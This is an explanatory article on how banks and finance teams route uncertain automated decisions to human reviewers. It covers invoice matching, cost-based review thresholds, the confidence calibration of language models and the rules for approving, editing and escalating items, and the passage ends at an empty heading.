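# Human review of exceptions in automated financial processing: routing, approvals, escalation and records

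## What an exception queue is and where finance uses one

Banks and finance departments use software to process invoices, payments, fraud alerts and account reconciliations, and it can complete many of them without a person. An *exception* is an item that the software routes to a person, because of a rule or the software's own uncertainty. Exceptions wait in an *exception queue*, an ordered list with rules for who takes each item and by when. The person who decides an exception is its *reviewer*. In *straight-through processing*, an item goes from receipt to posting or payment with no human action.

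An exception queue can catch only the errors that the software sends to it, so an incorrect invoice that looks ordinary never reaches a reviewer. Reviewers may also approve incorrect items that do reach them. Sending more items to the queue can reduce the number of errors that bypass review, but it gives the same few reviewers less time for each item, so they may miss more.

### One invoice, from arrival to payment

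Suppose a company orders 100 boxes of printer paper at $30 a box. The warehouse records that 90 arrived. A few days later the supplier emails a PDF invoice for 100 boxes, $3,000 in all.

The software must first extract the supplier, invoice number, line items, tax, total and bank account from the PDF. *Agent Gym* (2026), which describes a framework for improving agents through human feedback, lays out a nine-stage pipeline for processing invoices. One component identifies the document type, and a language model extracts the fields into a fixed format. Four rounds of checks follow, covering intake, content, outside facts (such as whether a tax number has a valid check digit) and arithmetic. The system then sorts the line items into standard categories, writes out a decision and logs it. Each stage saves a numbered file, so an investigator can later find where a wrong figure came in. If a check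 leads to rejection, the system skips the remaining checks, which saves work but can leave other faults undiscovered until the supplier sends a corrected invoice.

The next step is matching. A two-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order, and it succeeds here because both show 100 boxes at $30. A three-way match adds the goods receipt, the warehouse's record of what arrived, and it fails here by ten boxes, or $300. Firms usually tolerate small differences, such as a rounding error or a percent or two on price. Matching software may use more than these three documents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), which catalogues agents for business tasks, describes a matching agent that also uses limits, earlier invoices and customer-specific rules.

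A water bill has no purchase order to match against, so most of the work is coding, which means choosing the ledger account and the property or department to charge. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), whose author works with the invoice-software vendor PredictAP, describes software that predicts every field and gives each prediction a confidence score. PredictAP's product sends an invoice to a person when its confidence in the supplier, the property or the account is low.

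All this produces a *machine proposal*, the decision or data that the software suggests before a person acts. For the paper, the proposal might be to pay $2,700 now and hold $300. If the warehouse had recorded all 100 boxes, the software would have posted the invoice and scheduled the payment itself. The invoice went to the queue because ten boxes were missing. A firm's tolerances and confidence thresholds determine how many other items go there.

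The reviewer opens an *evidence packet*, which holds the proposal, the source documents, the results of the checks and the reasons for the referral. Perhaps she calls the warehouse and learns that the last ten boxes came a day late and nobody entered them. She has the receipt corrected and approves the full $3,000. The software's proposal followed correctly from the records, but the records were incomplete, so the proposal was wrong. Her decision goes into a *decision record*, along with the evidence and the rules in force.

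### How many invoices need a person

*The State of ePayables 2025* (Bartolini, 2025), a report by the research firm Ardent Partners sponsored by the payments vendor Bottomline, surveyed 204 accounts-payable professionals. The average exception rate was 18.4% and the average straight-through rate was 35.4%, which leaves 46% of invoices in neither group. The most likely explanation is routine handling. About a third of invoices had no purchase order, and many firms require a manager to approve such an invoice even when nothing is wrong with it. Nearly half of all invoices still arrived on paper or in another form that staff had to process by hand. The share of invoices that somebody handles is therefore closer to 65% than to 18%, and two firms' exception rates are comparable only if both firms count the same things as exceptions.

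Bartolini also compares the fifth of organisations with the lowest costs and shortest processing times to the rest. The leading group had an exception rate of 11.1%, against 20.9% for the others, and linked 84% of invoices to a purchase order, against 47.3%. Much of a queue's length may therefore depend on whether anyone raised a purchase order before the invoice arrived. But some of the gap is built into the comparison, because exceptions raise cost and delay, the measures Bartolini used to pick the leading group.

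Vendors publish more favorable numbers. SAP's *Redefining accounts payable* reports that 83% of invoices pass through its business network without exceptions, and reports more than 92% "no-touch" processing for one customer, Deutsche Telekom. SAP promotes the network as a way to stop faulty invoices at the source. An invoice returned to the supplier may never count as the buyer's exception, although somebody still has to fix it.

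### In the loop, on the loop, and maker-checker

*Human-in-the-loop* means that a person must approve an action before it is carried out. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts alone while a person monitors it and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of a US bank supervisor's document, gives much the same definitions and adds that the monitor needs "authority and practical ability to intervene". Practical ability matters because someone watching payments on a dashboard may have the authority to stop them but not enough time if they leave within seconds.

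The term "human-in-the-loop" is used loosely. *Learning from Accountants* applies it to a whole system in which the software finishes the clear cases and people handle the hard ones. Within such a system, only the invoices in the queue have a human in the loop. The others have at most a human on the loop, meaning someone who monitors them, and in some firms nobody does.

*Maker-checker* is an older control that bars the person who prepares a transaction from approving it. For example, a clerk who enters a supplier's new bank account cannot also release a payment to that account. The rule is harder to apply when software proposes the transaction, because a reviewer who approves the proposal acts as its checker but becomes a maker by rewriting it.

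### The same structure in other parts of finance

Payment repair deals with instructions that a bank cannot execute as written. Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, a vendor's case study of the bank BNY, lists missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing fields, which staff once corrected by hand thousands of times a day. A wrong repair can send a large sum astray, and an unnecessary hold can do as much harm to the people waiting for the money. Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026) reports on a panel where the consultant Jagdeep Sahota cited a single payroll held back as a reason not to let AI agents move money independently yet.

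Fraud alerts leave reviewers the least time. A card payment must be approved or declined in a second or two, and a European instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds. The software therefore has to block or release most of these payments on its own, and reviewers often examine a payment only after it has been blocked or sent.

Money-laundering alerts come from software that monitors customers' transactions for suspicious patterns. An analyst closes the alert or escalates it, and an escalated case may end in a suspicious activity report to the authorities. US banks generally have 30 days to file one after they first detect the grounds for it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff, in which rules can find a high share of the truly suspicious cases but also produce a large number of false alarms. Better ranking shortens the queue but doesn't give the investigator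 the reason for escalating an alert or the evidence that supports it.

Reconciliation compares two records of the same thing, such as a bank statement and the company's ledger. Differences that the software cannot explain become exceptions. These seldom stop a payment, but an error can stay in the accounts for months, and a hurried reviewer can hide it by posting an adjustment that balances the books without explaining the difference.

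| Use | Typical exception | Time allowed | Passing a bad item | Stopping a good item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | Quantity or price differs from the order | Days to weeks | Overpayment, duplicate or fraud | Late payment, annoyed supplier |
| Payment repair | Incomplete address or bank code | Minutes to hours | Money goes astray | Missed deadline, unpaid wages |
| Fraud alerts | Unusual payee, place or amount | Seconds before payment, longer after a block | Loss that the bank may never recover | Customer cannot pay |
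| Money-laundering alerts | Pattern that fits a known scheme | Days to weeks | Unreported crime, penalties | Wasted investigation, intrusion on a customer |
| Reconciliation | Entry with no counterpart | Usually until the books close | Misstated accounts, hidden loss | Delay and extra work |

These differences limit where a design can be reused. A rule that holds every doubtful item until a person is free to review it causes little trouble for invoices due in a month, but it would keep customers waiting at the till if it were applied to card payments.

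### When agents investigate the exceptions

For a long time, the software only raised the exception and attached a code such as "quantity mismatch". The reviewer then opened the order, wrote to the warehouse and searched for the receipt. Language-model agents can now do much of this work. An agent is a program in which a language model picks a step, such as a database query, reads the result and then picks the next step. *AMLBench* (2026) uses an agent to trace stolen or laundered funds across blockchains. The agent starts from a few clues, requests transactions, follows the transfers that look relevant and submits a structured finding when it has no more queries to make.

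Invoice software follows the same pattern. In the catalogue of business agents, an exception-handling agent either resolves the item itself or offers the user alternatives based on earlier decisions. It starts with missing receipts, the fault in the printer-paper example. At BNY, an agent reads the address on a cross-border payment, uses a mapping service to work out which country "York" is in, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for human review. Microsoft, which supplies the bank with technology, reports that validations which took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, but it gives no error rate. PYMNTS's *Automation and AI Move Deeper Into Payment Exceptions* (2026) reports that 70% of payment-heavy firms plan to add or expand automated payment matching within a year, and describes AI moving from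 detecting problems to diagnosing them and recommending repairs.

The reviewer used to investigate exceptions herself, and now she judges an investigation the agent has already done, which is faster but makes her more dependent on the agent's account. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey about trading agents, argues that when one language model audits another, its conclusions are also unverified claims unless they rest on records. The survey therefore proposes that deterministic software keep the records and that every finding cite the ones it relies on. The same reasoning applies to exception review. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a similar requirement in a test of invoice screening. A program earns credit for flagging the right invoices and for naming the fault with enough amounts and line references for a reviewer to act on.

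A citation can still be wrong. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for a balance sheet and journal entries that each cited their source documents. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Stronger models have appeared since, so that score is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the type of error is more instructive. On a smaller set of the test cases, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, which a reviewer who checks only the figures would miss.

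About a third of the test bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total did not match its lines. In those cases, the model was supposed to flag the problem and not produce a balance sheet. When Tumpati and colleagues showed models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, exact scores rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models' detection of contradictions fell by 13 to 52 points. Feedback that helps an agent produce tidy accounts can therefore make it less likely to raise exceptions that a person needs to review.

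### An invented operation for the arithmetic

Numbers make the effects of a design choice easier to follow. The operation below and its figures are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Invoices a month | 10,000 |
| Wrong machine proposals | 200 |
| Invoices sent to review | 1,500, of which 140 are wrong |
| Catch rate | 80% |
| Wrong-change rate | 1% |
| Time and cost of one review | 6 minutes, $5 |
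| Cost of an undetected error | $400 |
| Cost of a wrong change | $50 |
| Reviewers | 2, with 126 working hours each a month |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals in the queue that reviewers correct or stop. The *wrong-change rate* is the share of correct proposals in the queue that they alter or reject. For example, Microsoft says that BNY's reviewers sent back some of an agent's responses out of habit, when nothing was wrong with them. The team running the agent made that judgement, however, and a reviewer might have disagreed.

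Each month, reviewers in the hypothetical operation catch 112 of the 140 errors they see and miss 28. They also wrongly change an average of 13.6 of the 1,360 correct proposals they review. Another 60 errors are among the 8,500 invoices processed without review, so 88 errors go undetected. The total monthly cost is $43,380, made up of $7,500 for reviews, $35,200 for undetected errors and $680 for wrong changes. Without review, the 200 errors would cost $80,000.

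The reviews take 150 of the 252 hours available, but that margin may be too small if invoices arrive unevenly or some take longer than six minutes. The flat $400 per error is also a simplification, since most real errors are small and a few are ruinous. At that rate, the errors reviewers miss cost $11,200 a month, while the errors that never enter the queue cost $24,000, which more accurate reviewing would not reduce.

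## Deciding which items go to a person

A *fixed rule* sends an item to a reviewer regardless of the software's confidence score. An *uncertainty trigger* does so when a score, usually the estimated chance that the software's proposal is right, crosses a threshold. Most queues need both, because each misses errors that the other can catch.

### Fixed rules

Suppose a criminal takes over a supplier's email account and sends an invoice with a new bank account number. The PDF is clear, the total matches the purchase order, and the software extracts the number correctly. The software may justifiably report 99.9% confidence, because the score measures only whether it read the page correctly. Nothing on the page shows whether the account belongs to the supplier. A rule that sends every changed bank account to a person, who phones the supplier on a number already on file, protects against this fraud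 regardless of the score.

Other common rules send a payment to a person when it is the first to a new payee, the amount is above a limit, there is a possible match with a sanctions list, or a document is missing. The law may forbid paying a sanctioned person, so a firm cannot weigh the cost of checking against the chance of a match. Amount limits exist because a large mistake does more harm. If a goods receipt is missing, the software lacks the evidence for a sound proposal.

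*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) adds technical failures to the list, including output in the wrong format, a critical field with no supporting evidence on the page, a failed arithmetic check, an unfamiliar document type, a timeout and an unrecognised currency. Each should "fail closed", meaning the item goes to review or quarantine, because otherwise a check that never ran can look the same as one that passed.

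Fixed rules are easy to explain and to test, since an auditor can enter a changed account and see whether the payment stops. But a rule that stops payments to changed bank accounts will mostly stop legitimate ones, because most changes are genuine, and somebody can avoid a $5,000 limit by submitting two invoices for $2,600 each. A rule also covers only the risks its author thought of.

### Approve, review or block

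For finer sorting, many systems score each item by the estimated probability that the machine's proposal is wrong and set two thresholds on that score. The software completes items below the lower threshold, blocks items above the upper one and sends those in between to a person.

Blocking an item makes sense only when the problem is in the item itself. If a bank's software proposes to release a transfer, a high chance of fraud is a good reason to stop the transfer. If the software has probably misread a genuine invoice, refusing the invoice would penalize the supplier for the software's mistake. An invoice system may therefore use only the lower threshold for reading errors and keep the upper one for suspected duplicates and fraud.

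### When a review is worth its cost

The lower threshold comes from comparing two average costs. If p is the probability that a proposal is wrong and L is the loss when a wrong one goes through, accepting an item without review costs p·L on average.

A review costs c in the reviewer's time. With a catch rate of d, wrong proposals still cost p·(1 − d)·L after review. With a wrong-change rate of f, and a cost of K for each wrong change, the reviewer also does damage worth (1 − p)·f·K. Review is cheaper when

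p·L > c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·K

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides gives

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the full cost of the review. Solving for p gives the threshold above which an item should go to a person:

p* = (c + f·K) / (d·L + f·K)

In the invented operation, a review costs $5, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and they spoil 1% of correct proposals at $50 each. The numerator is therefore $5.50. With a loss of $400, the denominator is $320.50, so p* is about 1.7%. The table varies only the loss.

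| Loss if a wrong item goes through | Review when p exceeds | Confidence needed to skip review |
|---|---|---|
| $6.25 or less | Never worth it | Any |
| $40 | 16.9% | 83.1% |
| $400 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| $10,000 | 0.07% | 99.93% |

A single confidence threshold for all amounts is therefore wrong. The threshold that suits a $400 loss would waste reviewers' time on $40 items and accept a chance of error 25 times too high on $10,000 ones. Single thresholds are easy to find, though. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims that uses a default threshold of 0.7 at both stages. If the confidence score is an accurate probability, that threshold accepts up to a 30% chance of error, which at the invented operation's costs would suit a loss of about $22. The threshold is configurable, and a firm that used such a tool for payments would need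 to vary it with the amount.

The 8,500 invoices that skip review in the hypothetical operation contain 60 errors, or 0.7%. That is below the break-even rate of 1.7%, so reviewing all of them would cost more than it saved. But an invoice with the same 0.7% chance of error and $10,000 at stake is worth reviewing, because that chance is ten times the invoice's own break-even rate.

Lonkar derives a similar rule, using a single figure for the chance that a field is still wrong after review, and also concludes that no universal threshold fits fields with different consequences. A firm has to measure the inputs to either version, above all the catch rate. If reviewers caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, p* would double to 3.4%. The rule would then send fewer items to review, although a manager who discovers that reviewers are missing errors may be tempted to send more. The rule also assumes that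 a reviewer is available to take the item.

The upper threshold comes from the same kind of comparison. If blocking a good item costs $50 and blocking a bad one costs nothing, then with the invented figures, blocking becomes cheaper than review once p passes about 34%.

A fixed rule can be sensible even when most of the items it stops are fine, because a check can cost much less than the loss it prevents. Suppose a call to confirm a changed bank account takes half an hour and costs $25, with $10,000 at risk. The call pays for itself if more than one change in 400 is fraudulent. A firm may have no reliable estimate of that rate, and with a fixed rule it does not need one for every item.

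### Calibration

The cost rule is only as reliable as its estimate of p. A confidence score is well *calibrated* when it matches actual accuracy, so that items scored 95% are right 95% of the time.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one model from each of six AI companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows results for two of the models in the easier version of the test, where the folder held only the relevant documents.

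| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60–79 | 5 | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

Fable 5 also gave one answer below 60, which was right. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated in the top group but much too high in the 80–89 group, though 20 answers are few to judge by. GPT-5.6-sol put every answer in the top group and got 17% of them wrong. Both models have since had successors. Sánchez, who works for Toryx, also found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million", so the models did somewhat better than the table shows.

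A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. These figures give an error of about 4.5 percentage points for Fable 5 and 15.6 for GPT-5.6-sol.

A firm could remove most of GPT-5.6-sol's gap by subtracting 16 points from every score. The scores would then be close to calibrated on average but still nearly useless for routing, because almost every answer would score about 83%. Routing also requires wrong answers to score lower than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

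A confidence score's calibration is much easier to fix than its ability to separate correct items from incorrect ones. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) built a confidence score for invoice fields extracted by a language model, then adjusted it on a separate set of checked items. The calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034, but the AUROC, which measures that separation, barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926.

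A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one type of item. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with a calibration error of 0.045 overall and 0.312 on items about dates and times. An invoice team should check calibration separately for due dates, totals and bank accounts. It should also check its answer key, which is often its own reviewers' past decisions and so contains both missed errors and wrong changes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), correcting faulty marking raised one model's accuracy by four points and another's by three, and removed much of their apparent overconfidence.

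Very high confidence scores are hard to verify because the check requires so many items. Lonkar calculates that a firm must check about 2,995 items and find no errors before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The 0.07% threshold for a $10,000 loss would require nearly 4,400. Both figures assume that items are independent, but invoices that share a supplier's template tend to go wrong together. Few firms have enough large invoices to show that a score of 99.93% is accurate. Until they do, a fixed limit on the amount is safer.

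### How well language models' confidence predicts their errors

General tests from 2026 mostly find that models' confidence is somewhat informative but too high. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. The models scored between 0.103 and 0.367, and five did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but one of Google's newest models came last.

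Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that all eight models were overconfident on questions that involve images. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 points for the best-calibrated model and reached almost 60. Moore (2026) compared 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found that those that reason before answering gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

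A model can be far too confident and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its predictions averaged 62%, and it solved 10% of the problems, but it ranked solved problems above unsolved ones with an AUROC of 0.714. Open mathematical problems are very different from invoices, and a ranking of that quality would still leave many errors among the high scores.

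Results from business documents are more directly relevant. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC, reports tests of two models on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The table compares their AUROC figures with Kumar's for invoices. Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each fragment of text as it writes.

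| Signal | Kumar | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.550–0.736 |
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | Not compared |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 0.544–0.728 |
| Several signals combined | 0.928 | 0.908–0.997 |

Neither test covers the strongest current models. Kumar used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a test set of only 267 fields, while Jin and colleagues used two fairly small models. Models have since become better at reading documents. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on pages from financial documents, and GPT-4o preserved 72% of the important facts, compared with 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better reading leaves fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors may not come with low confidence.

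### Other signs of an error

Running the model several times exposes errors that vary from run to run. If a model reads a smudged total as $3,000 twice and $8,000 three times, the disagreement is a good reason for review. But if it mistakes the buyer's name for the supplier's on every run, comparing the runs won't reveal the error. Jin and colleagues found many such consistent errors. Five runs also cost five times as much as one and can produce only a handful of distinct scores, too few for a threshold like 1.7%.

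Consistency checks test whether the figures agree with each other. An invoice total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, less any discount. A closing bank balance should equal the opening balance plus credits, less debits. Some account numbers contain check digits that expose most typing errors. A check may fail because the supplier added up wrongly, even though the software read the page correctly, so the reviewer needs to see which figures disagree. A passed check is little evidence that fields outside the sum are correct. In the OCBC tests, such rules added little because the misread values still looked valid and the documents contained no numbers with check digits.

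There are better clues on the page itself. Kumar found that a score based only on how legible the page was to a conventional text scanner slightly outperformed one based on the language model's token probabilities. Jin and colleagues also compare a value's position with where the same field appeared on similar past documents. This comparison can flag a date that the model read correctly but took from the footer, where it may be the day someone printed the invoice. The comparison is weakest for a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout, but a fixed rule for new payees would already send that case to a person.

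A separate verifier is a second model that judges the first one's answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports keeping it separate. It found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from near zero to as much as 60%.

The shares of right and wrong answers that a verifier accepts are a better guide to its value than its overall accuracy. In the invented operation, a verifier that accepted all 10,000 proposals would be right 98% of the time but catch no errors. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, judging other models' answers to image questions, accepted 84% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Sánchez measured a correlation of 0.43 between different companies' models in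 which questions they got right, which fell to 0.21 after provisional regrading. At OCBC, adding a second model still raised the share of real-invoice fields that the software could approve from around 40% to 49%, at a target of no more than 10% errors.

### How much the software can complete alone

In *selective prediction*, the software completes only the items whose score clears a threshold. Its two measures are *coverage*, the share of items automated, and *selective risk*, the error rate within that share. The invented operation has a coverage of 85% and a selective risk of 0.7%. Raising the threshold reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged, but it reduces risk only if wrong items tend to score lower than correct ones. A firm therefore has to plot risk against coverage on checked items.

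Jin and colleagues found that the way fields are ranked greatly affects how many the software can approve. With a target of at most 10% errors among approved fields, the software could approve 0.1% to 7% of fields using stated confidence alone, and 49% to 72% using the combined score with the second model. With a 5% target, the combined score allowed it to approve 28% to 68%.

Even a 5% error rate is far too high for unattended payments, and that rate is for single fields. If an invoice has ten fields, each with an independent 5% chance of error, about 40% of invoices will contain at least one wrong field. Lonkar therefore argues for calibrating confidence on the unit the firm acts on, which for a payment is the whole set of critical fields. The OCBC results started from a low baseline, though, since the two models got only 52% to 64% of fields right before any selection.

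### A test for unattended document reading

Lonkar's November 2026 study sets out how a firm should decide whether a document-reading system may work without review. It presents a theoretical framework with mathematical results, illustrated with four made-up documents, and does not test any system.

The framework starts from the financial fact, which includes the value, currency, sign, period and party, along with the place on the page that supports them. One of the made-up documents, a bank statement, shows a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees leaving the account. If software records the payment as money coming in, the fact is wrong even though the amount is correct. The running balance would then no longer add up, and the failed check would send the item to a person.

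Each critical type of error, such as a wrong sign or currency, gets its own maximum rate. The system passes only if the upper end of the uncertainty range for each error rate is below that maximum. Lonkar proves that a weighted average cannot replace these separate limits, because one system can always have a higher average than another and still be worse on a critical measure. Lonkar and colleagues report that the document reader MinerU2.5 scored almost 96% on a standard measure of matching text but got only 54% of currency symbols and units right.

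Finally, the firm selects the threshold with the lowest combined cost of errors and reviews, among those that meet every limit and send reviewers no more items than they can handle. It uses one set of documents to choose the threshold and tests it once on another. If no threshold qualifies, the system must not work alone, and the firm must not loosen the limits after seeing the results. This procedure is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how much money it saves, and it requires more checked documents than a small finance department is likely to have.

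### VERA-8B and the missing certificate

In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) report measurements of routing in a related task. They trained a small language model, VERA-8B, to read companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and flag nine kinds of audit risk, such as weak internal controls or doubt about a company's survival. Each flag must quote the filing. They used 1,352 filings for training, 199 for choosing the model, 99 for calibrating its confidence and 310 for the final test. No company appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

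A statistical procedure first uses the calibrated score to rule out answers, leaving "risk", "no risk" or both. If only "risk" remains, and every flag has a genuine quotation that passes the system's evidence rules, the system automatically marks the filing positive. If only "no risk" remains and the output contains no flags, it automatically marks the filing negative. Everything else goes to a person, including confident answers with faulty evidence.

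On the test set, this produced 76 automatic positives, 182 automatic negatives and 52 filings for manual review. The selective risk was 1.94% (five errors in 258 automatic decisions). Liu and Chen report no errors among the automatic negatives, so all five were among the positives, an error rate of 6.6%. All 76 positives had quotations that passed the evidence check.

The published accuracy implies nine wrong decisions across the 310 filings. If both figures count errors in the same way, the routing sent four of the nine to review and let five through without review. About 30% of the test filings contained a risk. Risks are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the automatic positives there.

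Liu and Chen issued no deployment certificate for this system because its statistical upper bound on wrongly admitted findings was too high to meet the standard. They therefore present the routing figures as diagnostics and make no guarantee about future filings. They do not give the bound's value, but the small calibration set is a likely reason it was too high. If a quarter of the set's 99 filings were automatic positives, as in the test, there would be about 24. By the formula in Lonkar, even if all 24 decisions were correct, the upper bound would be about 12%.

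### Confident errors

Uncertainty triggers don't catch errors that have a high confidence score, and such errors are common. In the harder version of Sánchez's test, which surrounded the evidence with irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, though provisional regrading reduced that share to about half.

Better signals give low scores to some errors that had high stated confidence. In one OCBC example, a model mistook the print time for the invoice date and stated 94% confidence, while the combined score was 8%. But with any scoring method, some errors will still score above the threshold. One system in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* made six errors among 819 answers with a confidence of 0.97 or higher. If those answers were invoices in the invented operation, reviewing all 819 would cost about $4,100 in time and catch roughly five errors. At $400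 per error, that would save $1,920, so the cost rule would not send the invoices for review. The rule would send all 819 to a person if each error cost $10,000, because the saving would then be $48,000.

Other errors are unrelated to the score. In the printer-paper example, the software read every document correctly and the warehouse's record was wrong. If the warehouse had instead recorded 100 boxes when only 90 came, all three documents would have agreed and the company would have paid for paper it never received. Fixed rules can stop the kinds of error somebody has foreseen. A firm finds out about the others from complaints, stock counts or random audits, which include items regardless of their score.

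## What reviewers may do: approve, edit, escalate or reject

A reviewer who opens an item can approve the software's proposal, edit it, pass the item to someone else or reject it. She makes a different claim about the item with each choice, and the queue needs rules for what happens next.

| Action | What the reviewer asserts | Who may take it | What happens next | Reason to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
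| Approve | The evidence supports the proposal | A reviewer within her limit who did not prepare or edit the item | Posting, or a separate decision to pay | Brief, but fuller if a check failed |
| Edit | One or more fields are wrong, and these values are right | A trained reviewer, with bank details locked for most staff | The checks run again and somebody else approves | The field and the evidence for the new value |
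| Escalate | Somebody else should decide or advise | Any reviewer | A named person or team takes the item, and payment stays on hold | Authority, expertise or suspected fraud |
| Reject | The proposal, or the transaction itself, should not go ahead | Any reviewer for a proposal, often a manager for a transaction | A new proposal, or closure and notice to the supplier | What is wrong and what would fix it |

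### Approving data and authorising payment

Confirming that an invoice is accurate and ordering its payment are separate decisions. The European Union's Financial Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, separates them for spending from the EU budget. An officer checks the documents that show the creditor's entitlement and endorses the claim as "certified correct". The authorising officer then issues a payment order, and an accounting officer pays it. US federal law has a similar division. Under a statute published on GovInfo, a disbursing official may pay only on a voucher that an authorised person has certified.

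Loose wording can make it unclear whether a reviewer has approved a payment or certified it. In *Veterans Affairs--Liability of Alexander Tripp* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had to decide which of the two a signature meant. A director at the Department of Veterans Affairs had signed a voucher for a staff retreat that included $823 for a sunset cruise, an improper use of public money. The text above his signature began "I certify" and described the services as proper for payment. GAO nevertheless treated the signature as an approval, confirming that the department had received the services, and not as a certification authorising the Treasury to pay, so the department had billed the wrong person.

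In most exception queues, reviewers decide whether the software's reading is correct. Lonkar therefore leaves the release of payments to the firm's existing authorisation and maker-checker controls, however well a reviewer has checked that reading. Button labels such as "Confirm invoice details" and "Release $3,000" make clear which decision the reviewer is making, while "Approve" could mean either.

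### Editing

A reviewer who edits an item becomes a maker, so the edited item should go back through the checks. Changing one field can invalidate a check on another. A new supplier name requires a new sanctions search, and a new currency may push the amount over a limit. Without a second round of checks, a dishonest employee could also get a harmless invoice through the first round and then change the payee.

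If an edit changes the payee or the amount, any earlier approval lapses, because the approver agreed to a different payment. An earlier approval can remain valid after a change of ledger account. The editor may not give the approval herself in either case.

In the invented operation, reviewers alter or reject about 126 proposals a month, counting both the errors they catch and the correct proposals they spoil. Giving each of these a second six-minute review would add a modest 12.6 hours of work, at a cost of about $630. A second reviewer who noticed 80% of the wrong changes would recover about $540 of that cost, before counting any fraud the rule prevented. But the operation has only two reviewers, so when one is away, nobody can approve the other's edits.

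Correcting the record behind a proposal is often better than editing the proposal itself. In the printer-paper example, the reviewer had the warehouse's receipt corrected. If she had instead replaced the proposed $2,700 with $3,000, the invoice would have gone through for the same amount, but the warehouse's stock record would still have been ten boxes short.

A reviewer can correct a total that the software misread, but if the supplier added up wrongly, the supplier has to issue a new invoice or agree to the correction. Under a comparable rule in the EU regulation, an officer may correct an obvious clerical error in a grant or contract application only after the applicant confirms the correction. Lonkar proposes storing the printed text separately from the interpreted value, so that editing the value leaves the printed text unchanged.

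### Escalating for authority, expertise or suspected fraud

When a reviewer thinks she knows the answer but the amount exceeds her approval limit, she escalates the item to a manager. She should include a recommendation so that the manager can decide without repeating the investigation. When she lacks expertise, for instance on the tax treatment of a foreign service contract, a specialist can answer the question and return the item to her to decide.

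Reviewers need a way to escalate suspected fraud outside the payment team, because a colleague or manager may be involved. A criminal may also control the supplier's mailbox, so an email asking about the invoice could warn them. Investigators need to hold other payments to the same account, preserve the messages and limit who can see the case. If a money-laundering alert leads a bank to file a suspicious activity report, US law forbids the bank to tell the customer.

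A single "Escalate" button that sends everything to the reviewer's manager handles only the first of these well. A manager who is authorized to approve $50,000 knows no more than the reviewer about who owns a bank account. The queue should therefore require reviewers to give a reason for escalating, and each reason should have its own destination and time limit.

Organisations sometimes decide how to escalate fraud only after a loss. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services investigated the theft of $7.8 million through the department's grant payment system. The resulting report, *HHS's Grant Payment System Lacked Effective Internal Controls*, recommends written procedures for escalating fraud and informing the people who need to know. It lists the recommendation as not yet implemented, with an update due at the end of December 2026.

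### Rejecting a proposal or a transaction

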